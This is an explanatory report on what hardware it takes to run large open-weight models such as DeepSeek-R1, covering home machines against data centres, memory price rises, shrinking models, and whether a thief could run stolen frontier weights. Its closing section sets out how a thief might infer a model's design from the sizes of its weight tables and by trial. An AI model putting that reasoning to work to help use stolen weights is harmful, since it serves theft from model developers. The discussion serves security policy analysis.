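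EXO Labs tested a split set-up in which a DGX Spark read the prompt and a Mac wrote the answer. The Spark read 8,192 tokens in 1.47 seconds, compared with 5.57 on the Mac alone. It sent each layer's cache to the Mac while working on later layers, so the transfer added no delay. The Mac then wrote 32 tokens, or about 25 words, in 0.85 seconds. The whole job was 2.8 times as fast as on the Mac alone. For a 1,000-token reply, the Mac would spend 27 seconds writing in either case, so the whole job would be only about 15% faster.

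The test also used a model with 8 billion parameters. The Mac and the Spark must both hold the model's weights, and a Spark's 128 GB can't hold R1's 404 GB, so an owner would have to buy at least four Sparks. storus recommended adding a Spark to a Mac for DeepSeek's models anyway. But according to a guide on longform.social, the public version of EXO's program did not use the Spark's graphics processor, so buyers could not repeat the demonstration. For a model of R1's size, a newer Mac is a more promising way to shorten the wait than adding Sparks.

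### How a data centre serves hundreds of people at once

A data-centre server can share each fetch of the weights among many conversations, a technique called batching. With a mixture-of-experts model, batching works well only when there are very many conversations.

Of R1's parameters, 17 billion serve every token and 654 billion belong to the experts, of which the router picks 8 out of 256 in each layer. Any one token therefore skips a given expert with a probability of 248 ÷ 256, or 31/32. If b conversations choose their experts independently, then

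billions of parameters read per step = 17 + 654 × (1 − (31/32)ᵇ)

Each step writes one token in every conversation.

| Conversations at once | Parameters read per step | Parameters read per token written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 billion | 37 billion |
| 4 | 95 billion | 24 billion |
| 32 | 434 billion | 14 billion |
| 256 | 671 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 1,000 | 671 billion | 0.7 billion |

Four people sharing a home machine would each get text at 40% of a single user's speed, so together they would get only about 1.6 times as much. A server handling more than a few hundred conversations at once already reads the whole model at every step, so adding conversations doesn't require reading more weights. vLLM (2026), whose free software many companies use to serve models, accordingly recommends the DGX Spark for one user or small batches.

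The sharing is limited because each conversation still needs its own key-value cache, and eventually arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. DeepSeek spread the experts over many servers so that each card stored only a few of them. This left memory for caches and let each expert process tokens from a huge number of conversations.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the results DeepSeek published for the 24 hours up to noon on 28 February 2025. V3 and R1 together processed 608 billion tokens of input and generated 168 billion. More than half of the input was already cached from earlier requests. Each server had eight H800 cards, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for export to China. A server generating text produced about 14,800 tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. One server was therefore generating text for about 700 people at once, and each of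 them received it slightly faster than the owner of an M3 Ultra would.

The figure of 14,800 excludes the servers that were busy reading prompts. Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* gives the average number of cards in use as 1,814, or about 227 servers. Averaged over all of them, the output was about 8,600 tokens a second per server, 490 times the Mac's. ServeTheHome priced a server with eight such cards at $400,000, 42 times the price of the Mac. DeepSeek's servers therefore produced about 12 times as much output per dollar of hardware. The true gap is wider, because the Mac's 17.5 tokens a second doesn't count the time it spends reading prompts.

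Buying one of these servers would not give the same result at home, because R1's 8-bit weights don't fit on one. But others could copy the method. In May 2025 the team behind the free program SGLang reported matching DeepSeek's performance on 12 rented servers with 96 H100s in total. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives the speed of each server as 52,300 tokens read and 22,300 written per second, with 2,000-token prompts.

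The gap is wider with newer chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis regularly tests R1 on current hardware, counting both tokens read and tokens written. When each user received 57 tokens a second, an H200 handled 1,302 tokens a second and the newer GB300 handled 8,552. NVIDIA reports 1.18 million tokens a second for R1 on a rack of 72 of its latest chips. At that rate, the rack would take less than eight minutes to handle as many tokens as an M3 Ultra writes in a year.

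The advantage depends on users accepting a moderate speed. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, H100s that gave each user 40 tokens a second served about 605 people at once, at $1.19 per million tokens. At 99 tokens a second each, they served about 8 people, at $13.92 per million. SemiAnalysis warns that it counts chips differently for some set-ups, so small differences between its figures mean little, but this difference in cost is nearly twelvefold.

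### The cost of a million tokens

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* uses a formula that works just as well for a home machine:

cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

The hourly cost of owning a machine is its purchase price spread over three years, plus electricity. A $9,499 M3 Ultra costs 36 cents an hour before electricity. TweakTown's *Apple's new M3 Ultra runs DeepSeek R1 with 671B parameters* puts its power draw below 200 watts, which adds about 3 cents an hour at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 17.5 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $6.28 if the Mac runs day and night. If it is busy for only two hours a day, the purchase price is spread over a twelfth as many tokens.

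The table compares ways of running R1 by the cost of generating a million tokens. It assumes the cheap server draws 300 watts. The M5 Ultra's price comes from MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026). Its speed of 26 tokens a second is an estimate, set 50% above the M3 Ultra's because the M5 Ultra has 50% more bandwidth.

| Way of running R1 | Busy day and night | Busy two hours a day |
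|---|---|---|
| $2,000 server | $8.83 | $67 |
| M3 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | $6.28 | $69 |
| M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | about $9.40 | about $109 |
| DeepSeek's own service, early 2025 | $2.19 | $2.19 |
| A fleet like DeepSeek's, rented and kept busy | $0.52 | – |
| Eight A100 cards, rented for one person | over $230 | over $230 |

The cheap server costs a fifth as much as the M3 Ultra, but if both run constantly, each token costs more on the server because it uses more electricity and takes over four times as long to generate a token.

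DeepSeek also charged for input. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists $0.55 per million tokens read, or $0.14 if they were already cached. DeepSeek calculated that its day's traffic would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices, or about $3.35 per million tokens written. Of this, $2.19 was for output and about $1.16 was for input. Even with input included, the service cost roughly half as much as a home Mac running nonstop.

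DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) also puts the fleet's cost at $87,072 a day, assuming that a card rents for $2 an hour. Divided by 168 billion tokens, that is $0.52 per million, including the cost of reading all the input. Lee thought that H100s rented for $1.75 to $2.50 an hour on long contracts, which would put the cost at $0.45 to $0.65 per million. DeepSeek's real income was well below $562,027, partly because V3 was cheaper than R1, so the gap between cost and price exaggerates its profit.

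The Mac compares worse when the work of reading prompts is included. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* uses inputs of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. At 54 tokens a second per user, reading eight million prompt tokens and writing a million tokens in answer costs a large owner about $0.74 on GB200 chips and $5.31 on H100s. At the speeds MLX reached in May 2025, the same work would take an M3 Ultra nearly 37 hours and cost about $14.50, which is 20 times the GB200 cost but less than three times the H100 cost.

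Few people would buy such a Mac to save money. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) praises the machine but admits that several years of the most expensive Anthropic subscription would cost less and work better. Viticci's reasons for running models at home are privacy and enjoyment.

### Renting by the hour

Renting graphics cards is worth the money only if many people share them. Eight A100s serving one person generated R1's answers slightly more slowly than an M3 Ultra running MLX, which generated about 19 tokens a second. At $2 an hour per card, the eight would cost $16 an hour, which is the basis for the $230 in the table.

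But it is the cheapest way to run a private copy for somebody who wants only one answer. Writing 10,000 tokens takes about nine minutes and costs about $2.30. Downloading the 404 GB file first takes half an hour at the 220 MB a second that Presser got for LLaMA, and adds $8. The first long answer costs less than $11, and about 4,000 more answers of that length would cost as much as the Mac.

The price of the cheapest machine someone could buy to run a model is therefore a poor guide to who can use the model once. In early 2025, the cheapest machine that could run R1 cost about $2,000, but someone with a credit card could rent graphics cards for far less. They would need a company willing to rent to them, and that company could ask who they are or close their account, which nobody can do to someone running a server at home. Buying tokens from a shared service is cheaper still, but it is possible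 only for models that some company chooses to host.

### Which jobs suit a home machine

Hardware is barely an obstacle for someone who needs only a few good answers. Twenty answers of 10,000 tokens each take 14 hours on the $2,000 server. Even Kimi K3, at one token a second, finishes them in a little over two days. Nevo's view that running costs are negligible beside the cost of training holds for this person.

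An assistant that someone uses all day has to respond quickly, even late in a long conversation. Viticci got fast enough responses from Qwen3.8 Flash Next on a 256 GB M5 Ultra and, after only a few days of testing, made that model the default for two assistant apps. Qwen3.8 Flash Next is much smaller than R1. A model of R1's size can also run at home, but it responds more slowly and needs a more expensive machine. Hardware is still a small obstacle for anyone who can spend over $11,000 or settle for a smaller model.

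A home machine can also run an agent that works for days. DeepSeek's users sent about 1.6 tokens of new text for every token they got back. If an agent reads and writes in the same proportion, an M3 Ultra would take about 27 hours to write a million tokens, including two hours of reading. Fifty such jobs would take eight weeks one after another. Running them side by side might cut that to between two and three weeks, if the memory could hold all their caches. A hosted service could finish all fifty in about the time of one. Heim's argument begins to apply at this scale, because someone who thinks of agents as a workforce wants hundreds of them.

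A home machine can't run a service for thousands of people. If 10,000 people use the service at the same moment and each gets 21 tokens a second, it needs about 25 servers like DeepSeek's, which would cost around $10 million to buy or $9,400 a day to rent. Buying each person a Mac would cost $95 million. At this scale, the weights are worth little to an individual or a small group without the hardware. A large company or a government could easily afford $10 million, but would still need someone willing to sell or rent it the chips.

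Surveillance doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it involves a lot of reading and very little writing. An M3 Ultra could sort a million messages of 100 tokens each in about a week if it combined them into long prompts and wrote one token about each message. Seven or eight Macs could therefore keep up with 20,000 people who each send 50 messages a day. Watching 20 million people would take over 7,000 Macs, or 23 servers as fast as those in the SGLang test.

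## Whether the minimum hardware is getting cheaper

Whether running AI at home is getting cheaper depends on what the buyer wants. Since early 2025, costs have fallen for buyers who want a certain level of ability and don't care which model provides it. They have risen steeply for those who want a particular model, such as DeepSeek-R1, or whichever open-weight model is currently the best, at least if they want the whole model in memory.

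### The price of running R1

At 4 bits R1 takes up 404 GB, so the simplest machine for it is one with 512 GB of memory. Apple sold such a Mac Studio for $9,499 in March 2025. A year later it withdrew the 512 GB option and raised the price of the upgrade to 256 GB from $1,600 to $2,000, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026). That left no new Mac that could hold R1's 4-bit weights. By May Apple had withdrawn the 256 GB version too, and MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options* (2026) gives a wait of 9 to 10 weeks for the remaining 96 GB version. The 512 GB option returned on 28 October, after nearly eight months, with the newer M5 Ultra chip and a price of $22,299, as Miller reported in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026).

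The table compares this and other prices at two dates.

| Item | Earlier price | Later price | Times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio with 512 GB | $9,499 (March 2025) | $22,299 (October 2026) | 2.3 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | under $2,500 (August 2025) | $6,599 (second half of 2026) | at least 2.6 |
| Carrigan's 768 GB server | $6,000 (January 2025) | about $38,000 (second half of 2026) | 6.4 |
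| 64 GB of desktop memory | $131 (May 2025) | $1,245 (October 2026) | 9.5 |

The later price of the server is an estimate. Carrigan paid about $3,400 for 768 GB of memory, or $4.43 per gigabyte, and $2,600 for everything else. In the second half of 2026, server memory cost about $46.50 per gigabyte. At that rate the memory would cost about $35,700 and the whole server about $38,300, assuming that smaller modules cost as much per gigabyte and that the other parts haven't changed in price.

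The earlier price of the graphics card comes from the research group Epoch AI, and the desktop memory prices come from MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*. The $131 was that product's lowest price on record. Measured from its 2025 median of $184, the increase is a little under sevenfold.

The M5 Ultra should also generate R1's text about one and a half times as fast as the M3 Ultra, and Apple says it processes prompts up to four times as fast. The price per unit of generation speed has therefore risen by more than half, while the price per unit of prompt-processing speed may have fallen by about 40%. Someone who can afford the machine and mostly uses R1 to read long documents may get more for each dollar than in 2025.

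By TechRadar's figures, Apple charges $25 per gigabyte to upgrade a Mac from 96 to 256 GB of memory and about $45 per gigabyte to upgrade from 256 to 512 GB. Two 256 GB Macs with the smallest drive now cost $21,598, which is $701 less than one 512 GB Mac. The pair has twice the total memory bandwidth, but the owner has to link the two machines.

A home user can also run R1 with much less memory by keeping most of the model on a disk. In March 2025 a desktop with 96 GB ran a 2.5-bit version at 3.2 tokens a second. But this has become more expensive too. At MemRadar's prices, 96 GB of desktop memory cost about $200 in May 2025 and nearly $1,900 in October 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that contract prices for NAND flash, the type of chip used in solid-state drives, would rise by 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026,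 compared with 10–15% for ordinary memory.

Although the machines that can hold R1 at home have become more expensive, the model has become cheaper for large companies to run in modern data centres. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the newer GB200 chips do the same work for about a seventh of what it costs on H100s.

### Why memory became so expensive

Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the three companies that make almost all advanced memory chips now put AI customers ahead of makers of ordinary computers. The chip in the title had reached a record price for the nineteenth month in a row, although its design had not changed.

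Hobbyists first felt the shortage in late 2025. A 64 GB memory kit that Geerling bought for $209 earlier in the year was selling for $650 in December (*The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All*, 2025). Server memory prices rose at about the same time. Counterpoint Research (2026) put a 64 GB server module at $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and $450 in the fourth. It expected $700 by March 2026 and thought $1,000 was possible later in the year. The price actually rose by 150% in a single quarter after the Lunar New Year, according to Counterpoint's later figures in PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'*, which would have taken a $450 module to about $1,125.

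Forecasters have disagreed about how fast memory prices would keep rising. The market researcher TrendForce expected server memory prices to rise 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 证券时报's *集邦咨询：预估第三季Server DRAM合约价将季增13%—18%*. In *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, Li (2026) reports that industry sources expected an increase of more than 30%.

Nobody in these reports expects memory prices to return to early 2025 levels soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast of quarterly price rises in 2027 as 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5%. Together these would leave memory 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year, which would still leave them far above what Carrigan paid.

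### The best open-weight model of the day

Someone who always wants the best open-weight model also has to buy more memory each year. The table lists some of the leading models since LLaMA. The sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are calculated at 4.5 bits per weight, and the other sizes are those of actual 4-bit versions.

| Released | Model | Parameters | Size at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
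| February 2023 | LLaMA | 65B | 41 GB |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405B | 228 GB |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 404 GB |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1T | about 560 GB |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6T | about 900 GB |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.78T | 1,420 GB |

The parameter count rose 43-fold in 41 months, doubling about every seven and a half months. This rate overstates the growth of open models in general, because LLaMA was unusually small for its quality. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters in 2022, and the largest open models grew about sixteenfold in the four years from BLOOM to K3, doubling about once a year.

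Bandwidth requirements have grown much less than memory requirements. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, Kimi K2 uses 32 billion and Muse Spark Open 42 billion. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that GLM 5.2 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters. A buyer moving from one of these models to another may need more memory, but not much faster memory.

Models have grown and memory prices have risen, and the two effects multiply. In March 2025, one Mac Studio at $9,499 could hold R1, the leading open-weight model. Holding K3 with room for its working memory takes four, which would have cost about $38,000 at the 2025 price and cost $89,196 in October 2026. The total cost is therefore about nine times as high, with a factor of 4 from model growth and 2.3 from higher prices.

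A user can avoid most of that bill by running K3 from a laptop's disk, as two developers did, but the model then generates one token a second or less. In early 2025, R1 ran from disk three times as fast on a machine with a similar amount of memory. So the best open-weight model has become harder to run, even for people who accept slow speeds.

### A fixed level of ability

Newer small models can often do what much larger ones did a year before. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for the abilities of the world's best models to reach a model that fits on one gaming card. It first worked out how large such a model could be:

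memory needed = weights + key-value cache + overhead

Under Epoch's assumptions, the RTX 4090 has room for a model of about 27 billion parameters. The card has 24 GB of memory, or 22.4 GiB in the binary units that Epoch uses. Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for overhead. The limit for the 32 GB RTX 5090 is about 40 billion parameters. Somewhat larger models might fit, because the cache allowance is large by the standards of recent models. Even Llama-3-70B needs only about 1.3 GB for a text of that length at one byte per number. But reasoning models often write far more than 8,000 tokens, which requires more cache.

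Epoch then compared the best open models under these limits with the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

| Measure | Average lag, months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam MMLU | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
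| LMArena, in which people choose between two models' answers | 12.4 |

The four results are not independent, because the index includes both exams. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The LMArena figure fits that warning, since a model can't learn the answers to questions that users make up. Epoch notes that this measure has limitations too.

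In one of Epoch's examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch lists at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters, but people on LMArena still clearly preferred GPT-4's answers. Google's Gemma 2 27B overtook GPT-4 on LMArena in June 2024, a year after that version of GPT-4 came out.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated the finding in December without new measurements, and Epoch had published no update by the end of October 2026. Its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, allows a rough check. In the index's May 2026 scores, Qwen 3.5 Flash gets 144.9. This is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, released in February 2026, that would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025,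 scores 147.3, so the lag was at least ten months, near the upper end of Epoch's range. The finding seems to have held up, although the card now costs much more than it did when Epoch published the finding.

### What it costs to match R1

The same index puts the May 2025 version of R1 at 142.2. The uncertainty ranges of R1 and the 35B Qwen model overlap, so it is fair to treat them as equal on these tests. In nine months, the memory needed for this level of ability fell from 404 GB to about 20 GB.

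That more than made up for the rise in prices. At Counterpoint's price for the third quarter of 2025, 404 GB of server memory cost about $1,600. In the second half of 2026, 20 GB cost about $900, even though each gigabyte was nearly 12 times as expensive. The smaller model also doesn't need server memory. Qwen uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, about 1.7 GB at 4 bits, so ordinary desktop memory that reads 80 GB a second allows up to 47 tokens a second. The $2,000 server of January 2025 could generate at most 7 a second with R1.

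The two models have equal scores but aren't interchangeable. Osman, who builds systems for running models locally, says the newer Qwen3.6-27B beat a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. But according to the article accompanying his talk, the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning, so a buyer who needs obscure facts might prefer it.

### How quickly models have shrunk

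*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) studied the trend with a much larger collection of models. Puri, a researcher at RAND, averaged each model's scores on six tests for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, Puri selected the models with an average above a given cutoff and found the size below which a quarter of them fell. For a cutoff of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. It also dropped for the other cutoffs Puri tried, from 30% to 50%, and on each test separately.

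The study has some weaknesses. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to these tests. The measure could also fall because people uploaded many more small models, even if the smallest model able to reach the score stayed the same size. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the tenfold drop probably describes the year before that, although Puri's paper is dated January 2026.

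Other researchers, cited by Osman, found a very similar rate. They studied 51 open models on five tests and described a "densing law", in which the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every three and a half months. That is almost an elevenfold reduction in a year. The two studies used several of the same or closely related tests, so tuning to benchmarks could have inflated both results.

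Osman predicts that a model as good as GLM 5.2 will fit on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters and the card can hold about 40 billion, so the size would have to fall nearly 19-fold. That would take about 15 months at the rates above. His forecast would therefore still hold if the trend slowed slightly, but neither study gives a reason why the trend must continue.

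Hugging Face's comparison holds the amount of memory fixed instead of the models' ability. For each of five dates from May 2024 to May 2026, Hugging Face picked the best open-weight model that ran at 5 tokens a second or more on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory.

| Date | Best model | Score on the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
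| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The drop in March 2025 is a mistake, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and the article's rule should have selected it again. Most of the improvement came in two jumps. The first came with a switch to mixture-of-experts models. The second came in April 2026, when small reasoning models improved and heavier compression made V4 Flash fit.

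The article concludes that the laptop's "intelligence" doubled every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. That comparison means little, because a score of 20 on this index doesn't represent twice the ability of a score of 10. The laptop's chip also improved between 2024 and 2026, with about 50% more memory bandwidth. But even allowing for these objections and the loss from compression, the rise from 10 to 47 reflects a real improvement.

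### The gap between open and closed models

Reports on open-weight models often give a different lag, the one between the best open model of any size and the best closed model. Epoch AI put this lag at an average of four months from January to May 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October.

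This gap depends on which companies publish their weights and how good their models are, and it doesn't measure what hardware those models need. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, nearly 7 points more than the 35B Qwen model, but it has a trillion parameters, too many to fit in the memory of one gaming card.

Someone with limited hardware has to wait first for an open model with the ability they want, and then for a smaller model that matches it. In October 2025 Epoch estimated the first wait at around three months. In August 2025 it had estimated the total wait for a gaming card at 6 to 12 months. Limited hardware therefore adds roughly three to nine months, although the two estimates used different tests.

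### What each view can claim

Nevo and others who consider hardware a small obstacle can point to the falling cost of the hardware needed for a given ability. If a model is good enough to help with a particular crime today, one that fits on a gaming card will probably be good enough in about a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten V100s, older data-centre cards that are sold second-hand, would provide more than the highest estimate for any of these campaigns, and Puri puts their total cost at a few thousand dollars. But Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, and says this is not yet fully proven. The trend also does not show that the newest and largest models are easy to run.

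For those models, the evidence supports the view, held by Heim and others, that hardware determines the value of the weights. Holding the best open-weight model in memory at home costs about nine times as much as it did in March 2025. Large companies face higher prices too. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce expects memory to account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. But these companies are better placed to get memory. 蘇 reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026) that long-term contracts limit the price rises on some server memory, and that the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027 as manufacturers move more production to servers.

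Home builders are right that there is no fixed minimum, but it can rise as well as fall. The $2,000 server for R1 was possible in January 2025 because 512 GB of second-hand memory cost $400. A price like that has to be given with a date, as well as a speed and a level of quality. The memory shortage has also given people a strong reason to accept slower speeds or choose a smaller model, because in the second half of 2026 a gigabyte of desktop memory cost nearly 100 times as much as a gigabyte on a solid-state drive.

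## Whether runs of released models predict what a stolen one would need

A stolen model would need the same memory and bandwidth as a released one of the same size and design. But the designs of the models in the previous sections were public. A thief with a closed model might not know its design or have a program that can run it, and the model might be much larger than any that hobbyists have tried.

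### What hobbyists had besides the weights

Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in an evening, working from Meta's paper and code. Users of later models have had more help, because developers often prepare the software before releasing the weights. In January 2025, Willison noted that Mistral had its new 24B model ready to download in Ollama at the time of the announcement. That June, Han and Han (2025) thanked Google's team for enabling Unsloth to support Gemma 3n from its first day.

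Gerganov added support for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to llama.cpp (2026) on 10 February, about a week before the 397B version came out. In the comments, a contributor had explained details of the design to the reviewers and confirmed that the model still ran with the latest code, so this person presumably already had a copy. Apple and Meta prepared Muse Spark Open together in much the same way.

Hobbyists also help one another. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2025) counts 28 proposed changes to the program in one week, including fixes for crashes on particular Windows machines and faster code for particular processors. A small group would not own enough different computers to find all these faults.

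A thief who kept a model secret would get none of this help. Publishing the weights would attract volunteers but would also reveal the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to recognise a stolen copy that someone had published or put online as a service.

### What a weights file leaves out

llama.cpp's own files contain nearly everything the program needs. The listing for *Llama 3.1 70b IQs* includes the name of the design, the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary. Whoever converts a model to this format has to supply those details. A company's own file might hold only large tables of weights, each with a name and a size.

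A thief could work out much of a model's design from the sizes of its tables alone. In Llama 3.1 70B, the table of tokens has 128,256 rows of 8,192 numbers, which gives the size of the vocabulary and the width of the model. Eighty groups of similar tables mean eighty layers. But the keys in a layer take up 1,024 numbers per token, which could be 8 heads of 128 numbers or 4 heads of 256. The sizes also don't show the activation function, a fixed curve that the model applies to its intermediate results, or the constant it uses to encode each token's position. The tokenizer, which converts between text and token numbers, is often a separate file.

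*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers whether a thief could guess the architecture. One respondent suggests trying each common activation function and keeping the one that gives the best test results. That would work for a few familiar choices. Five unknown settings with four plausible values each make 1,024 combinations, which a thief could test in 17 hours at a minute each. Ten such settings would take two years. Testing would not help if the model used an operation the thief had not thought of.

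Another participant guessed that the work would take "anywhere between many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the design contained. The range is so wide mostly because people outside the companies know so little about their designs. The same person thought the scenario unrealistic, because someone able to take the weights could probably also take important parts of the code. A further reply said that the design would then not be hard to work out. Nevo and colleagues at RAND likewise expect a thief who has the weights to get the design.

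In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo argues that these requirements are small compared with the cost of producing the weights. Ten engineers working for a year might cost $3 million, about 4% of the $78 million estimate for training GPT-4. A government could easily afford that, but a hobbyist could not. Nevo can therefore be right about the cost even if a missing design would stop most individuals.

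### Eight faults in Gemma

The LessWrong participant gave Google's Gemma as an example of how much effort this takes even with a paper and code. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) lists eight faults that Daniel and Michael Han found in about a week. One was a typo in Google's technical report, and most of the others were in programs that ran or trained the model.

In one of these programs, a number format was too coarse to store the positions of tokens in a long text. Near position 8,190, the format can represent only every 32nd whole number, so the program stored positions 8,190 and 8,191 both as 8,192, and the order of those two tokens was lost. Another fault was a missing marker at the start of the text. Without the marker, the model replied to a knock-knock joke with "Knock knock" instead of "Gemma who?"

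Some programs also used the wrong version of the activation function. Google had trained Gemma with an approximate formula, which turns an input of 2 into 1.9546, while the exact formula gives 1.9545. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, explains that the exact formula is wrong for Gemma because the weights fit the approximation.

Gemma ran despite these faults, so a thief who made similar mistakes would probably still have a working model that writes fluently but is somewhat worse than it should be. The Hans looked for faults because their training measurements weren't what they expected. If the company sells access to the model, a thief could also compare the stolen copy's answers with the real ones, but this wouldn't be possible for an unreleased model.

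Small faults are still common when a new model comes out. llama.cpp gained support for Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. According to the discussion in llama.cpp's *model* (2026), the previous version could not load Gemma 4 and reported an "unknown model architecture". Three and four days later, programmers were still proposing corrections to the way llama.cpp converted Gemma 4's tokens to text.

### Months of waiting for Qwen3-Next

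Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, is the clearest case of a new design delaying home users. Many of its layers replace the usual key-value cache with a fixed-size summary that is updated after every token, and llama.cpp had no code for this calculation. Some users converted the weights anyway, but the program stalled when they tried to run them. People discussing the problem that week expected full support to take months.

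vLLM (2025) announced on 11 September that its own program could already run the model. Its example used four graphics cards, so people with data-centre hardware could start immediately while those who relied on llama.cpp waited.

An early version of the llama.cpp code for Qwen3-Next produced nonsense. A group that publishes compressed models told SkyMind, in *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, that even the smaller models broke down completely after 139 tokens and the larger ones sooner. The group refused to publish any files until the code was finished. The programmers' notes, in llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next*, include "BROKEN: chunking" and a guess that someone had swapped the rows and columns of a table. The work took the programmers months, even though they had the published design and other people's working code to check against.

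Support came much sooner for later models from the same company. Support for Qwen3.5 came before its release. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has an unusual design, but 0dev's *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model* describes it as newly released when llama.cpp began to support it. Much of the delay therefore seems to occur when programmers first encounter a new kind of calculation.

A thief who also had the company's code would not need to reconstruct the model's calculation, but the code would probably run only on the kind of hardware the company uses. Renting similar hardware would be quicker than rewriting the program for a Mac. Programming agents may also make up for some of the volunteers a stolen model would lack. Dan Woods had Claude Code write Flash-MoE in March 2026, although the design of the Qwen model that Flash-MoE ran was public.

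### Leaked models as a test

The LLaMA leak is a poor test of what a thief could do with a secret model. As Nevo told Luisa Rodriguez, Meta was giving the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release them openly anyway. Nevo did not consider the leak a major security event.

A leak in January 2024 comes closer to a theft, because the developer had not published the model. On about 28 January, a user posted a 70B model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most of the first tests and ranked second to GPT-4 on one.

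Anyone with a suitable computer could run Miqu at once. The files that miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, posted were already compressed and in llama.cpp's format.

| File | Size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| 4-bit | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| 5-bit | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |

The 4-bit file was about as large as the 65B LLaMA that ran on a 64 GB laptop in March 2023. Within days, someone had also converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits so that other programs could use it, though this did not restore the lost precision. The notes to *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ* say that its tables of weights are arranged "less wrongly" than in an earlier attempt, and they show it running with Llama 2's public tokenizer.

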